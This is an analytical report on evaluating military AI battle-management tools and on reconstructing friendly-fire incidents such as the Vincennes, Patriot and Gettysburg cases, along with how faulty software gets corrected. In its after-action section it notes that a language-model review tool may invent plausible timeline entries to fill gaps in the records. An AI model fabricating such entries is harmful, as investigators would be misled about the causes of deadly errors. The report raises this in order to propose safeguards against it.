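Checking can use up much of the time that the machine saves. Suppose an operator needs 30 seconds to check a plan. Checking ten plans then takes five minutes, which reduces the team's speed advantage over an unaided staff from 120 times to about three. With 6,000 solutions to 20 problems, an operator would need two and a half hours to check the 300 solutions for each problem. In practice the software ranked its options, so operators could look at the top few. The most useful measure would then be how often the top-ranked option was valid, but the Air Force has not published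 that figure.

In DASH 3, people and machines produced complete plans, and the machines did better on quality too. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the official release, reports that 97 per cent of the best software's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 per cent of people's plans. People typically took 19 minutes. Machine recommendations were up to 90 per cent faster, and Ohlund said that the systems could produce plans in under a minute. Cutting 19 minutes by 90 per cent leaves nearly two minutes, so these figures too must measure different things. The team saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output.

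Ohlund gave Breaking Defense several reasons for caution about the large gap between 48 and 97 per cent. His team had deliberately chosen problems outside the operators' normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience with electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents to read beforehand, and people forgot or misremembered them. The company that scored 97 per cent had adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the text in its copy so that its software could read it. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

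The 97 per cent is also the score of the best of seven tools, compared with a figure for people in general, and picking the best tool inflates the result. If all seven had a true score of 80 per cent and each made 30 plans, the highest score would average close to 90 per cent by chance alone. Chance could not explain the whole gap, but the typical tool may have beaten the operators by much less than the best one did.

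The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff announced effects such as a closed airfield by hand, a method known as "white carding". In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Finney, who commands the squadron that hosts the experiments, described weather as a key focus of DASH 3, but Ohlund said in the official release that it was not a primary one. Closing an airfield is a poor test of whether software will send an infrared weapon into cloud, so DASH 3's higher score is weak evidence that the companies had fixed the fault Claude described after DASH 2.

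### What the Air Force has not published

The Air Force's releases on the three 2025 sprints did not give the number of operators or the number of plans that judges scored. Without the number of plans, readers cannot tell how precise the scores are. If people made 25 plans in DASH 3 and 12 were valid, the score is 48 per cent, but their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28 to 68 per cent. With 250 plans and the same score, the range narrows to about 42 to 54 per cent.

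The scoring is just as unclear. The releases do not explain what made a plan "tactically valid", who decided, or whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine. They also do not rate the difficulty of the scenarios, so outsiders cannot tell whether the rise from 70 per cent in DASH 2 to 97 per cent in DASH 3 reflects an improvement or a different task.

A much smaller experiment in Brazil is easier to judge because its sample and limits are reported. Three Brazilian Air Force fighter pilots rated 15 answers from an AI assistant on a scale from 1 to 5. The answers came from putting the same five questions, all based on one chapter of a tactics manual, to each of three models. *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026) cautions that the numbers are too small for a statistical comparison of the models. The experiment is far weaker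 evidence than DASH 3 could be.

Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that his team also wanted to use DASH to learn how quickly commercial firms could supply useful tools, and whether the model of 52 choices was sound. Seating programmers beside the battle managers and letting the programmers change the code between runs suits those purposes. But it makes DASH awkward as a safety test, because the software changes between the start and end of the fortnight, and the people judging it have helped to build it.

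Ohlund uses "human on the loop" to mean that the computer makes and ranks all the recommendations and a person makes the final decisions. This is usually called "human in the loop", since nothing happens without the person's approval. Good results from such a team would not carry over to a launcher that fires unless somebody stops it, which is what "on the loop" usually means.

### The sprints of 2026

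MASH, the May 2026 experiment, passed each problem through three companies' tools. The first proposed possible actions, the second matched weapons to them, and the third built a plan. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint to ensure mission*, Henley quotes Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, as saying that one tasking had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour "a week ago", and that with the software they could finish five or six in that time. The team had also had a week's practice, a problem that swapping the order of the runs is meant to solve. The analysis was still going on when Ohlund spoke to DefenseScoop for *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*, and he offered only "initial trends", which again pointed to faster decisions and more options.

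Joining tools together can also compound their errors. If each of the three tools gives a valid answer 90 per cent of the time, and nobody corrects the errors, all three answers are valid only 73 per cent of the time. An experiment on a chain of tools therefore needs to score each tool as well as the final plan, so that engineers can tell which software to repair when the plan is bad.

The next DASH, in July 2026, improved the design by having a member of the Space Force lead the crew and by changing the rules of engagement while the scenario was running, according to Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH*. Changing the rules is a good test for automated defence because it can reveal software that keeps following outdated ones. Air Force researchers also took measurements during the runs, with and without the companies' tools, but the release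 doesn't include them.

### From the laboratory to larger exercises

Tools that do well in these experiments can move on to larger ones. Finney calls this the "experimentation-to-exercise process" in DefenseScoop's *How the Air Force is experimenting with AI-enabled tech for battle management* (2025). His squadron, the Shadow Operations Center-Nellis, runs a series of experiments each year, ends the series with a larger event called Capstone, and passes the results to exercises such as Bamboo Eagle, in which the services practise fighting together in a contested theatre.

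Experiment 3, in June 2025, had the best comparison of the series. Software in the Maven Smart System, a widely used American military AI platform, recommended how to deal with new targets while operators worked out their own answers without it. Observers recorded where the two differed, according to Henley (2025), in *Air Force Battle Lab advances the kill chain with AI, C2 Innovation*. Because the software and the operators faced the same problem at the same time, neither could gain an advantage from practice or an easier scenario. A difference doesn't show which answer was right, so someone has to judge each case. The Air Force didn't publish how many differences there were or how often each side was judged right.

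Capstone 2025 followed in November, and its participants included Americans, Britons and Canadians. Each day the staff used the same scenario, targets and air tasking orders (the daily instructions that assign aircraft to missions) but made conditions harder. DefenseScoop's *Latest Air Force capstone tests AI, joint integration for battle management* lists the added difficulties as more capable threats, bad weather, weapons shortages and closed air bases.

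Early in the week, operators noticed discrepancies in the recommendations of Maverick, a Palantir tool that matches weapons to targets. They changed its priorities, and its recommendations became more accurate, Captain Stephanie Albanese said in the official release (Henley, *Capstone 2025*). This is the clearest published case in the series of operators catching a machine's mistakes and acting on them. But they used the adjusted tool on the same scenario the next day. A new scenario on the last morning would have shown whether Maverick had improved in general or only on that week's targets.

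The same release reports more than 300 solutions during the week but not the share that worked. In SIGNAL Media's *The ShOC-N Continues To Provide the Rigor*, Finney said the detailed analysis is in an after-action report too sensitive for public release. He also said, ahead of those exercises, that improvements in tracking friendly forces would go into Bamboo Eagle 26-1 in February 2026 and that work on replanning missions would feed into 26-3 later in the year.

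The largest exercises serve a different purpose. In July and August 2025 the Department of the Air Force combined several exercises, including Bamboo Eagle 25-3 and the Space Force's Resolute Space, into one series across the western Pacific. General John Lamontagne said in the U.S. Space Force's *Exercising at scale* (2025) that the series involved 400 aircraft, 15,000 airmen and 50 locations. The lessons commanders reported there were about where to put people, how to keep headquarters connected, and which decisions to delegate to officers at the front. In *Large-Scale Exercises Explained* (Barrera, 2025), General Chance Saltzman, then head of the Space Force, described Resolute Space as training on an unprecedented scale. Neither account includes measurements of any automated tool's performance.

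Such exercises still matter for automated defence, because a laboratory can't easily reproduce a crew that has worked nights for three weeks while its link to headquarters keeps failing. But they are a bad place to discover an error rate, because so much happens at once that analysts will struggle to tell whether the software, the link or the lack of sleep caused a wrong label.

Britain's Cobra Warrior 26-2, which ran from 14 September to 2 October 2026, was an exercise of this broad kind. The Royal Air Force described it as the country's largest air exercise for defence of the homeland. Allison (2026), in *RAF to fight above Britain in huge air defence exercise*, lists its aims as integrating allied forces quickly, operating from British bases, sustaining complex missions and fighting in contested airspace. Because these aims concern forces and bases, pursuing them would not by itself produce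 evidence about automation.

### Wargames played by software

Under the rule of three, testers need thousands of runs to rule out a rare error. No air force can put real crews through that many raids, but software players could do it. In late 2025 the Air Force asked companies for wargames in which AI agents represent "every entity", react on their own, and play against each other, against people or on teams with people.

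A year later this was still mostly a plan. Eliahu Niewood, who directs the department's studies and analysis, said on 30 November 2026 that the Air Force intends to use AI in wargames for both its own side and the enemy's (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). He said the Air Force does not really know how to include the fog of war (the confusion and missing information of combat), even for its own side. The other gap he named is that an adversary may think differently and put different limits on its machines. He suggested that AI "personas" of commanders and operators might help with the confusion.

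Until somebody compares those personas with real operators, a long run of games without a wrong engagement proves little about a crew. After 6,000 such games, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate of wrong engagements at 0.05 per cent of games, but that limit applies only to the simulated operator in the simulated sky. If the real operator accepts one false "hostile" label in five when tired, and the persona never tires, more games will narrow the estimate without correcting it. More games also won't correct for enemy tactics that the designers did not think of.

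The games could be more useful earlier, for choosing what to test. The staff could have the agents play thousands of raids, pick the few dozen in which the defence came closest to firing on friendly forces, and run those raids with real crews.

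## Reconstructing an engagement and finding the cause of an error

When a crew fires on a friendly aircraft in one of those raids, the umpire can score the error but can't tell what caused it. The software may have mislabelled the track, the screen may have left out something the operator needed, or the operator may have ignored a correct warning. Analysts tell these apart by rebuilding the engagement second by second from what the equipment recorded and what the crew remembers. They can do this only if somebody set up the right recordings beforehand.

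### What to record

Seven kinds of record are enough to explain most automated engagements. The last column gives examples for the air base's survey drone.

| Record | Question it answers | At the air base |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor inputs | What could the machine have known? | Each radar echo, and the silence after each friend-or-foe query |
| Track history | Did a label or number move from one object to another? | Every position, track number and change of identity |
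| Classification and confidence | What did the machine conclude, and when? | "Small fixed-wing drone, 0.83", then "hostile" |
| Screen contents | What could the operator see? | Whether the map's date was on display |
| Human actions, with times | Who did what, and how long did they have? | The operator accepts "hostile" two seconds after it appears |
| Software, model and data versions | Can engineers repeat the error? | The program, the classifier and the previous day's map |
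| Orders in force | Was the crew allowed to fire? | The weapons control status and any special order on drones |

Investigators can easily overlook what the operator saw on the screen, because a log of the software's calculations does not record what it displayed. If the classifier's confidence score was only 55 per cent and was two menus deep, the operator saw the word "hostile" with no sign of that uncertainty.

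Versions matter most for trained models. An engineer can read a fixed rule to see why it raised an alert, but usually has to rerun the same model on the same input to study a model's error. The base therefore has to keep a copy of the old classifier when it trains a new one.

With a full set of records, analysts can test a suspected cause by changing it and replaying the engagement with everything else the same. At the air base they would load the current map and leave the echoes, the classifier and the settings alone. If the software no longer proposes "hostile", the old map was a necessary part of the cause. Analysts can't test the operator's decision in the same way, because the operator now knows that the drone was friendly.

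### Lining up the records

Analysts first convert all recorded times to one clock. If the console's clock runs five seconds behind the radar computer's, an operator who took two seconds to accept the "hostile" label will appear to have accepted it three seconds before the software proposed it. To correct this, analysts look for an event that both machines recorded. When the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988, a recording of a radio distress channel picked up the sound of the missiles launching, according to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). An analyst can match such a sound to the launch time in the ship's computer. A timing error can also cause the failure itself, as in 1991, when one in Patriot's software left a battery unable to engage an incoming Scud missile.

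Analysts also need the crew's memories, because logs don't record what people expected. The NATO Joint Analysis and Lessons Learned Centre's *JALLC Analysis Handbook* (2024) describes its analysts' task as combining objective data with personal accounts, including conflicting ones. Interviewers should question each person alone before anyone has watched the replay or compared notes, because operators who watch the replay first may later recall it instead of their own experience. Interviewers should then show the replay and ask about the differences.

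The handbook's scale of complexity runs from a quick after-action review with no further checking to in-depth data collection. A wrong shot deserves in-depth data collection, but a unit back on watch the next day may have time only for a quick review.

Once the timeline is complete, five questions help to separate the causes:

- Machine. Did the software give a wrong answer for the inputs it received?
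- Display. Did the machine hold the right information but not show it where the operator would look?
- Training. Would other crews with the same training make the same error?
- Procedure. Did the crew follow its instructions and still go wrong?
- Command. Who put this crew in this position, with this equipment and these orders, and what did they know?

An error can have more than one cause. To find out whether training was one of them, the base needs to test more than one crew. If it shows the recording to six other crews and four accept the false label, it can stop blaming the operator who was on watch.

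### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus carrying about 290 people on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. The ship carried Aegis, a system that links radar, computers and missiles. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation.

The airliner took off at 06:47 Greenwich time, 27 minutes late and from an airfield that Iran's air force also used. The Vincennes was already in a gun battle with Iranian small boats. An operator labelled the new track "unknown, assumed enemy". About three minutes later the identification supervisor reported a military friend-or-foe code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and another operator put an "F-14" tag on the large screen. One officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. The captain raised a hand to show he had heard.

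The ship sent repeated radio warnings and got no reply. In the last minute an operator began calling out that the aircraft was descending. At 06:54, about seven minutes after the radar first detected the airliner, the captain turned the firing key. He had known of a possible threat for three minutes and 40 seconds.

A courier took the ship's data tapes to a naval laboratory in Virginia, where engineers reconstructed each button press at most of the consoles. Fogarty's team merged the tapes and the testimony into one timeline and underlined every entry that came from the tapes, so that readers could tell the two sources apart. The tapes and the testimony differed on nearly everything that made the aircraft look like an attacker.

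| Near the moment of firing | What crew members reported | What the tapes showed |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | About 7,800 feet, descending | More than 12,000 feet, climbing |
| Speed | 445 knots | About 380 knots |
| Friend-or-foe code | A military code linked to F-14s | Only the civilian code 6760 |

According to the investigators, the military code likely came from a military aircraft parked at the airport. The operator's friend-or-foe equipment listened for replies only at a chosen distance, and this listening window did not move with the track he had selected. He selected the airliner as it left the airport and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. During that time the airliner flew on, but the window stayed over the airport. Weather that day also carried radio signals unusually far. The equipment worked as designed, but the design let an operator read one aircraft's code and attach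 it to another.

The false altitude is harder to explain. One supervisor remembered 7,800 feet, which was the airliner's real altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit. The operator who called out the descent may have read the range as the altitude. Fogarty called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist because the tapes and the testimony differed so much. They suggested "scenario fulfillment," meaning that the operator had decided an F-14 was attacking and may have unconsciously distorted the data to fit. The error was harder to catch because the ship's large screens could not show altitude, so anyone who wanted to check it had to look at a small readout on a console.

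Engineers could not recover from the tapes what the captain, his air warfare adviser and the tactical action officer did at their displays, so investigators had to rely on memory for the actions of the three people closest to the decision. The airliner's track number changed from 4474 to 4131 early in its flight. Two minutes before the launch, one operator called up 4474 for five seconds and got a different aircraft 110 miles away. The investigators ruled out a mix-up in the data link between ships, but a person could still have confused the two tracks.

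Senior officers read the same timeline and disagreed about the cause. General George Crist, who headed U.S. Central Command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". He pointed out that the captain's adviser could have checked it on the console in front of him. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that any one error had changed the outcome. He argued that without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "assumed hostile", silent and closing on the ship.

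If Crowe's argument is right, the ship would probably have fired on any silent airliner on that course that morning, and the rules and air routes needed more attention than the crew did. Fogarty recommended asking for new airline routes, but no change to the rules of engagement. He also thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on his computer's data.

Fogarty also asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens, to make the listening window follow the selected track, and to fly some target drones like airliners during live missile exercises. He recommended relieving the captain's air warfare adviser of radio duty and studying stress in ships' control rooms more fully. Crowe added that the large screen might show "ascending" or "descending".

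Some of the warnings had addressed an "Iranian F-14", so an airline pilot who heard them would have had little reason to answer. Fogarty proposed that ships read out the aircraft's transponder code. Crist rejected this useful idea because he considered the local command's revised warning adequate. He also censured the adviser, but the Secretary of Defense withdrew the censure on Crowe's advice.

The first public account had repeated the crew's errors. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Crowe had told the public the plane was diving and outside its air corridor. The ship's report, sent the same day, gave the altitude as 7,800 feet and descending. Both accounts came before anyone had analysed the tapes, which is a good reason to treat the first official version of any shooting only as an observation.

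### Patriot, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. In another case, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado, returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the board of inquiry. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The crew sent a friend-or-foe query and got no answer. With about a minute to decide, it fired in self-defence, killing both airmen.

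The board named eight contributory factors, and they cover most of the five questions.

Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were based on the many types in use around the world, so they were broad enough that a jet starting its descent to land met them. The board thought that programmers should have narrowed the criteria to the types Iraq had. Training added to the problem, because the Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. They practised against generic threats and were taught little about false alarms. If this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

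The Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment had probably lost power, with no warning to the airmen. The battery could still have used a simpler code that every coalition aircraft carried, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at a nearby battery and had limited information about the aircraft around it. The planners of the return routes had not allowed for the Patriots' positions. The board also criticised the rules of engagement, the battery's autonomous operation and the instructions to aircrew about flying without a working transponder.

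U.S. Central Command gave a shorter explanation. Its investigators blamed the Tornado's transponder for the misidentification and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing procedures and rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The two findings are compatible. An investigation into whether the crew broke a rule can end once it finds that they did not, but the British board also examined whether the rule was sound. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the incident had no single cause.

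The published British recommendations mostly concern British equipment and planning. They include a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure and a check of each aircraft's transponder after take-off. The board could not order changes to American software, so it asked British liaison officers at Central Command to follow up on what the Americans did.

Much less is public about the second aircraft, a U.S. Navy F/A-18 that Patriots shot down on 2 April, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook it for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). If all three were looking at the same faulty track, their judgements amounted to a single check. Central Command found that soldiers had broken launch procedures, but its public summary did not explain the misidentification,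 as NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed all three incidents and warned that there was often too little data to determine exact causes. It still found three shortfalls. Encrypted friend-or-foe identification had performed very poorly, battery crews knew little about what other sensors could see, and Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack better than airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. The board recommended repairing the identification system, adding safe return corridors and giving operators more control, with corresponding new software, displays and training.

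Many exercises had already exposed the identification failure, and the board was "puzzled" that it had never attracted enough support for a robust fix. The observation had been available for years, but it got this much attention only after two aircraft were lost.

### Why a good classifier can be wrong most of the time

Even a good system can make an error like the Tornado shootdown when almost everything in the sky it monitors is friendly.

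In a hypothetical set of 1,000 tracks, five are hostile. A classifier catches 99 per cent of the hostile tracks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others.

| | Tracks | Flagged as hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 5 | about 5 |
| Not hostile | 995 | about 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | about 15 |

Two flags in three are wrong, although the classifier is right about 99 per cent of all tracks. The same result follows from a short calculation with odds:

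odds after a flag = odds before × (share of hostiles flagged ÷ share of others flagged)

Here the odds are (5 ÷ 995) × (0.99 ÷ 0.01), or about 0.5, meaning one hostile track for every two that are not. The calculation also shows why confidence scores can mislead. If engineers trained a model on a collection in which half the objects were hostile, its score of 0.99 may be accurate for that collection. In a sky where five tracks in 1,000 are hostile, the same evidence gives a probability of only about 0.33 that a track is hostile.

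Friendly flights outnumbered missiles by a far wider margin over Iraq in 2003. The Defense Science Board compared 41,000 coalition sorties with nine ballistic missile engagements, a ratio it rounded to 4,000 to 1. The classifier in the example would have flagged about 410 of those sorties along with the nine missiles, so 98 per cent of its flags would have been wrong. For even half its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only about one sortie in 4,600.

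By that measure the Patriot force did well, shooting down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or one in 20,500. But it engaged only nine missiles, so two of its 11 targets, or 18 per cent, were friendly aircraft.

These ratios are rough because they count sorties rather than tracks, and one flight could pass several of the 60 or so Patriot units. The board estimated that there were millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft. The number of missiles is also uncertain. *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003) says the Army documented 23 Iraqi launches, while Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reported that Central Command said Patriots did not engage six missiles because of where they were going to land. If the calculation uses 23 missiles, the example classifier raises 18 false alarms for each real one instead of 46, which is still far too many for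 a crew to trust it.

A second check helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Suppose 95 per cent of friendly aircraft answer a friend-or-foe query and no hostile one does. Of the 15 flagged tracks, the query would clear nine or ten of the ten false alarms and none of the five real threats, so about 91 per cent of the remaining flags would be correct. The Tornado had no such protection, because Patriot's criteria already counted a missing reply as a sign of a missile, so the lack of a reply to the crew's query added little new information.

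It is also easy to start from the wrong ratio of military to civilian aircraft. The Department of Defense found that in the month before the Vincennes fired, American ships in the area issued 150 radio challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. A crew judging by those challenges would expect a warplane, even though more than 1,700 airline flights a week passed through the region. Neither figure is quite right for an unidentified aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by military and civilian aircraft, because crews had mostly challenged tracks that already looked military and most of the airliners came nowhere near the airfield.

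### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg was responsible for defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts against air attack in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces in Yemen were firing drones and missiles at American ships. The cruiser mistook two F/A-18s returning to the carrier for anti-ship missiles and fired at both. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile hit, and the second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

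The Navy dates the engagement to 22 December, local time, while the timeline in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) uses Zulu time, by which it was still 21 December.

At about 17:00 Zulu, the carrier's aircraft left to strike targets in Yemen. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, failed at about 18:00 and came back just after 21:00. The Houthis responded sooner than the Americans expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend against drones and missiles. The Gettysburg's captain was surprised enough to call his superiors about it.

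The cruiser then reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shooting, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The radar aircraft overhead was also having trouble. People on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and the returning jets appeared as "unknown". The ship fired at 23:25 and 23:26. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the battle watch captain gave no order to stop for almost five minutes. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

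These accounts do not establish whether a person or the software first identified the jets as missiles. They do describe several intermittent faults in the ship's friend-or-foe equipment, such as showing stale information, and the people on watch did not know it wasn't working. Navy officials said the problem also affected other ships and that the service had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the incident.

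Other causes arose before the engagement. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the 45 days before the shooting with the rest of the group it was defending. Planners had not fully approved that night's air defence briefing or sent it to every unit. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that he had failed to assess the cumulative risk.

The Navy's own summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists a lack of integrated training, of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and of cohesion across the group. All three concern people, and the summary leaves out the faulty identification equipment and the broken data link. A lessons officer who worked only from it would therefore send every recommendation to the training staff.

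The Navy judged the captain of the Gettysburg by a stricter standard than it had applied to the captain of the Vincennes. In 1988 Fogarty and Crowe asked whether the Vincennes captain's decision was reasonable given what he had been told. The Gettysburg investigators judged their captain's decision against all the information available to him and called it "neither reasonable nor prudent" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*). By that standard the Vincennes decision would look worse, because the ship's computer had the correct altitude. Either standard may suit a disciplinary case, but for preventing a repeat it matters more to learn why the right information never reached the captain.

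The changes are only partly public, because the Navy redacted many of the conclusions. Besides the software repairs, it began 15 training initiatives, and the investigating admiral recommended sending the report to dozens of units. The Navy relieved the captain in January 2025. Some of the aircrew had already given squadron mates their accounts, which ended up on social media. Investigators found that the aircrew were upset because nobody seemed to be acting to prevent another shooting.

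### The losses of 2026

Slayton (2026) reports in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that friendly fire brought down three American F-15s in the early weeks of the 2026 war with Iran. Sources told CBS News for *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* that Kuwaiti forces shot down an F-15 pilot, who ejected and was shot down again over Iran about a month later. Neither report includes an official finding on the cause, so blaming a classifier, a missing transponder reply or a mistaken order would be a guess.

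An F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. Two days later, Central Command said its preliminary assessment was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" after Iranian drone and missile launches in the area. The pilot ejected and is in good condition. Slayton notes that it is unclear whether anything hit the jet.

Pitas and Lang (2026) reported in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* that Iran's armed forces said another American F-16 had shot the jet down by mistake, while a semi-official Iranian news agency gave a different version. Central Command is still investigating. "Incorrect targeting" could describe a pilot's misjudgement, a wrong track on the data link or a controller's error. No public evidence yet supports one of these explanations over the others or shows that automation played any part.

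### AI tools for after-action review

Companies now sell software that they say can do some of this reconstruction. Saab, the Swedish defence firm, showed a tool called A3R at a training conference in Florida in December 2026. It uses AI to sift exercise data from many sources, including unstructured material, and suggest points for the after-action review, according to Halldale's *AI Turns Exercise Data Into After-Action Insights*. Armed forces are already trying it. Saab says the tool supports human evaluators rather than replacing them, but the announcement included no accuracy figures.

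Software could save much tedious work. It can transcribe hours of voice circuit recordings, match each sentence to the computer log, and find earlier tracks that behaved like the one in question. It could also link reports from different bases that describe the same fault in different words.

Using an AI tool to find the cause of an error is riskier. At least eight people on the Vincennes remembered the airliner as low or descending, but the ship's tapes showed it climbing. A tool that favoured the account most witnesses gave would report a descent. It might also fill the gap in the records for the captain's console, because a language model that has to produce a complete timeline can invent plausible entries. An analyst with many engagements to review and little time may accept the tool's explanation as readily as the operator accepted the "hostile" label.

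Some safeguards take little effort. Every sentence in the tool's draft should link to a recording and a time, so that an analyst can check it in seconds. The draft should distinguish what the equipment recorded from what people recalled, as Fogarty's team did with underlining. Before relying on a tool, the staff can test it on the records of an old engagement whose cause they already know. They can remove one log and see whether the tool reports the gap or invents events to fill it.

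## Changing the software or model in a fielded system

Once analysts know why a system produced a wrong result, someone has to correct the fault without breaking anything else and get the correction to every unit. The usual order is to warn the crews, choose the kind of change, make it, repeat the earlier tests, obtain safety and legal approval, release the new version, install it at each site and confirm that it works there. Writing the new code may be the quickest of these steps. In February 1991 the U.S. Army corrected a fault in Patriot's software in five days but took another ten to get the correction to a battery in Saudi Arabia, where it arrived a day after the battery needed it.

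### Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran. It killed 28 people and wounded 97, and no Patriot fired at it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, traces the failure to a rounding error in how the computer converted time. The software was conventional, with fixed arithmetic and no trained model.

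Patriot's radar first searches its whole beam. When it detects something that resembles a Scud, the software predicts where the object should appear next. The radar then processes only the echoes from a small region around that point, called the range gate. If an object appears inside the gate, the system treats it as a Scud. The prediction depends on the object's speed and the time of the last detection, so an error in time shifts the predicted position.

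The clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, which is exact. To make a prediction, the computer had to convert that count into seconds, and its registers held only 24 binary digits. Binary has no exact form for one tenth, just as decimals have none for one third, so the computer dropped the digits that did not fit. GAO's figures correspond to a loss of about 0.00000009537 seconds on every tick. In 100 hours the clock ticks 3,600,000 times:

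3,600,000 × 0.00000009537 seconds ≈ 0.3433 seconds

A Scud travels 687 metres in about 0.34 seconds at 2,000 metres a second, the speed that GAO's table implies. GAO's text gives a lower speed, 3,750 miles an hour, which would make the error about 575 metres. Either error was too large for Patriot, which lost the target once the range gate had shifted by half its own size, or about 137 metres.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
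|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

The error did little harm under the conditions Patriot's designers expected. They planned for the system to move around Europe, run for a few hours at each site and shoot at aircraft flying at up to twice the speed of sound. In Saudi Arabia it stayed in one place for days and faced missiles flying more than twice as fast as those aircraft.

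Israeli crews found the problem because they attached data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders had portable recorders too but did not use them, for fear of shutting the system down. On 11 February the Army's Patriot office in Alabama received the Israeli data, which showed a 20 per cent shift after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to time, so the limit takes one line to work out:

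8 hours × (50 ÷ 20) = 20 hours

The Army did not do this calculation. Officials thought the Israeli experience was unusual and assumed other crews did not run their systems for eight hours at a time. They still corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February.

On 21 February the office warned users that very long run times could shift the gate and told them a correction was on its way, but it did not define "very long". Officials presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. Alpha Battery, which was protecting Dhahran's air base, had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud arrived, so it must have started around the time of the warning or earlier.

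Crews could have cleared the error by switching the computer off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. Three restarts a day would have taken less than five minutes in total. GAO's account of the message includes no advice to restart. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, and Army officials blamed the delay on wartime transport. Faster delivery might have prevented the deaths, but so might a message specifying how many hours the system could run before a restart.

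### Warning the crews first

A useful warning states the system's limit, the conditions in which it applies, and what operators should do. A warning for Patriot might have read: "The system fails to track Scuds after about 20 hours of continuous running. Restart the computer every eight hours." For the air base that shot down its own survey drone in an exercise, it might read: "The software does not check the date of its airspace map. Load the current map at every shift change and whenever a corridor moves."

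Whoever issues the warning should also ask units to reply with how they use the system. The Patriot office assumed it knew how long crews ran their systems, and could have checked by asking each battery. At the air base, the replies might show that some units move their corridors three times a day, in which case checking the map once per shift isn't enough.

Workarounds have drawbacks. A restarting battery can't shoot for a minute or more, so neighbouring batteries need to take turns restarting (six of them protected Dhahran's airfields and ports). Crews also forget manual checks, especially after a few quiet weeks. These drawbacks are a good reason to keep working on the permanent correction after the warning has gone out.

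### A setting, the code or the model

Changing a setting is quick and easy to reverse, but it often only replaces one kind of error with another. For example, a classifier that flags any track scoring above 0.6 as hostile might catch all five real threats among 1,000 tracks and produce ten false alarms. Raising the threshold to 0.8 might cut the false alarms to four but miss one of the threats. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the threats are carrying.

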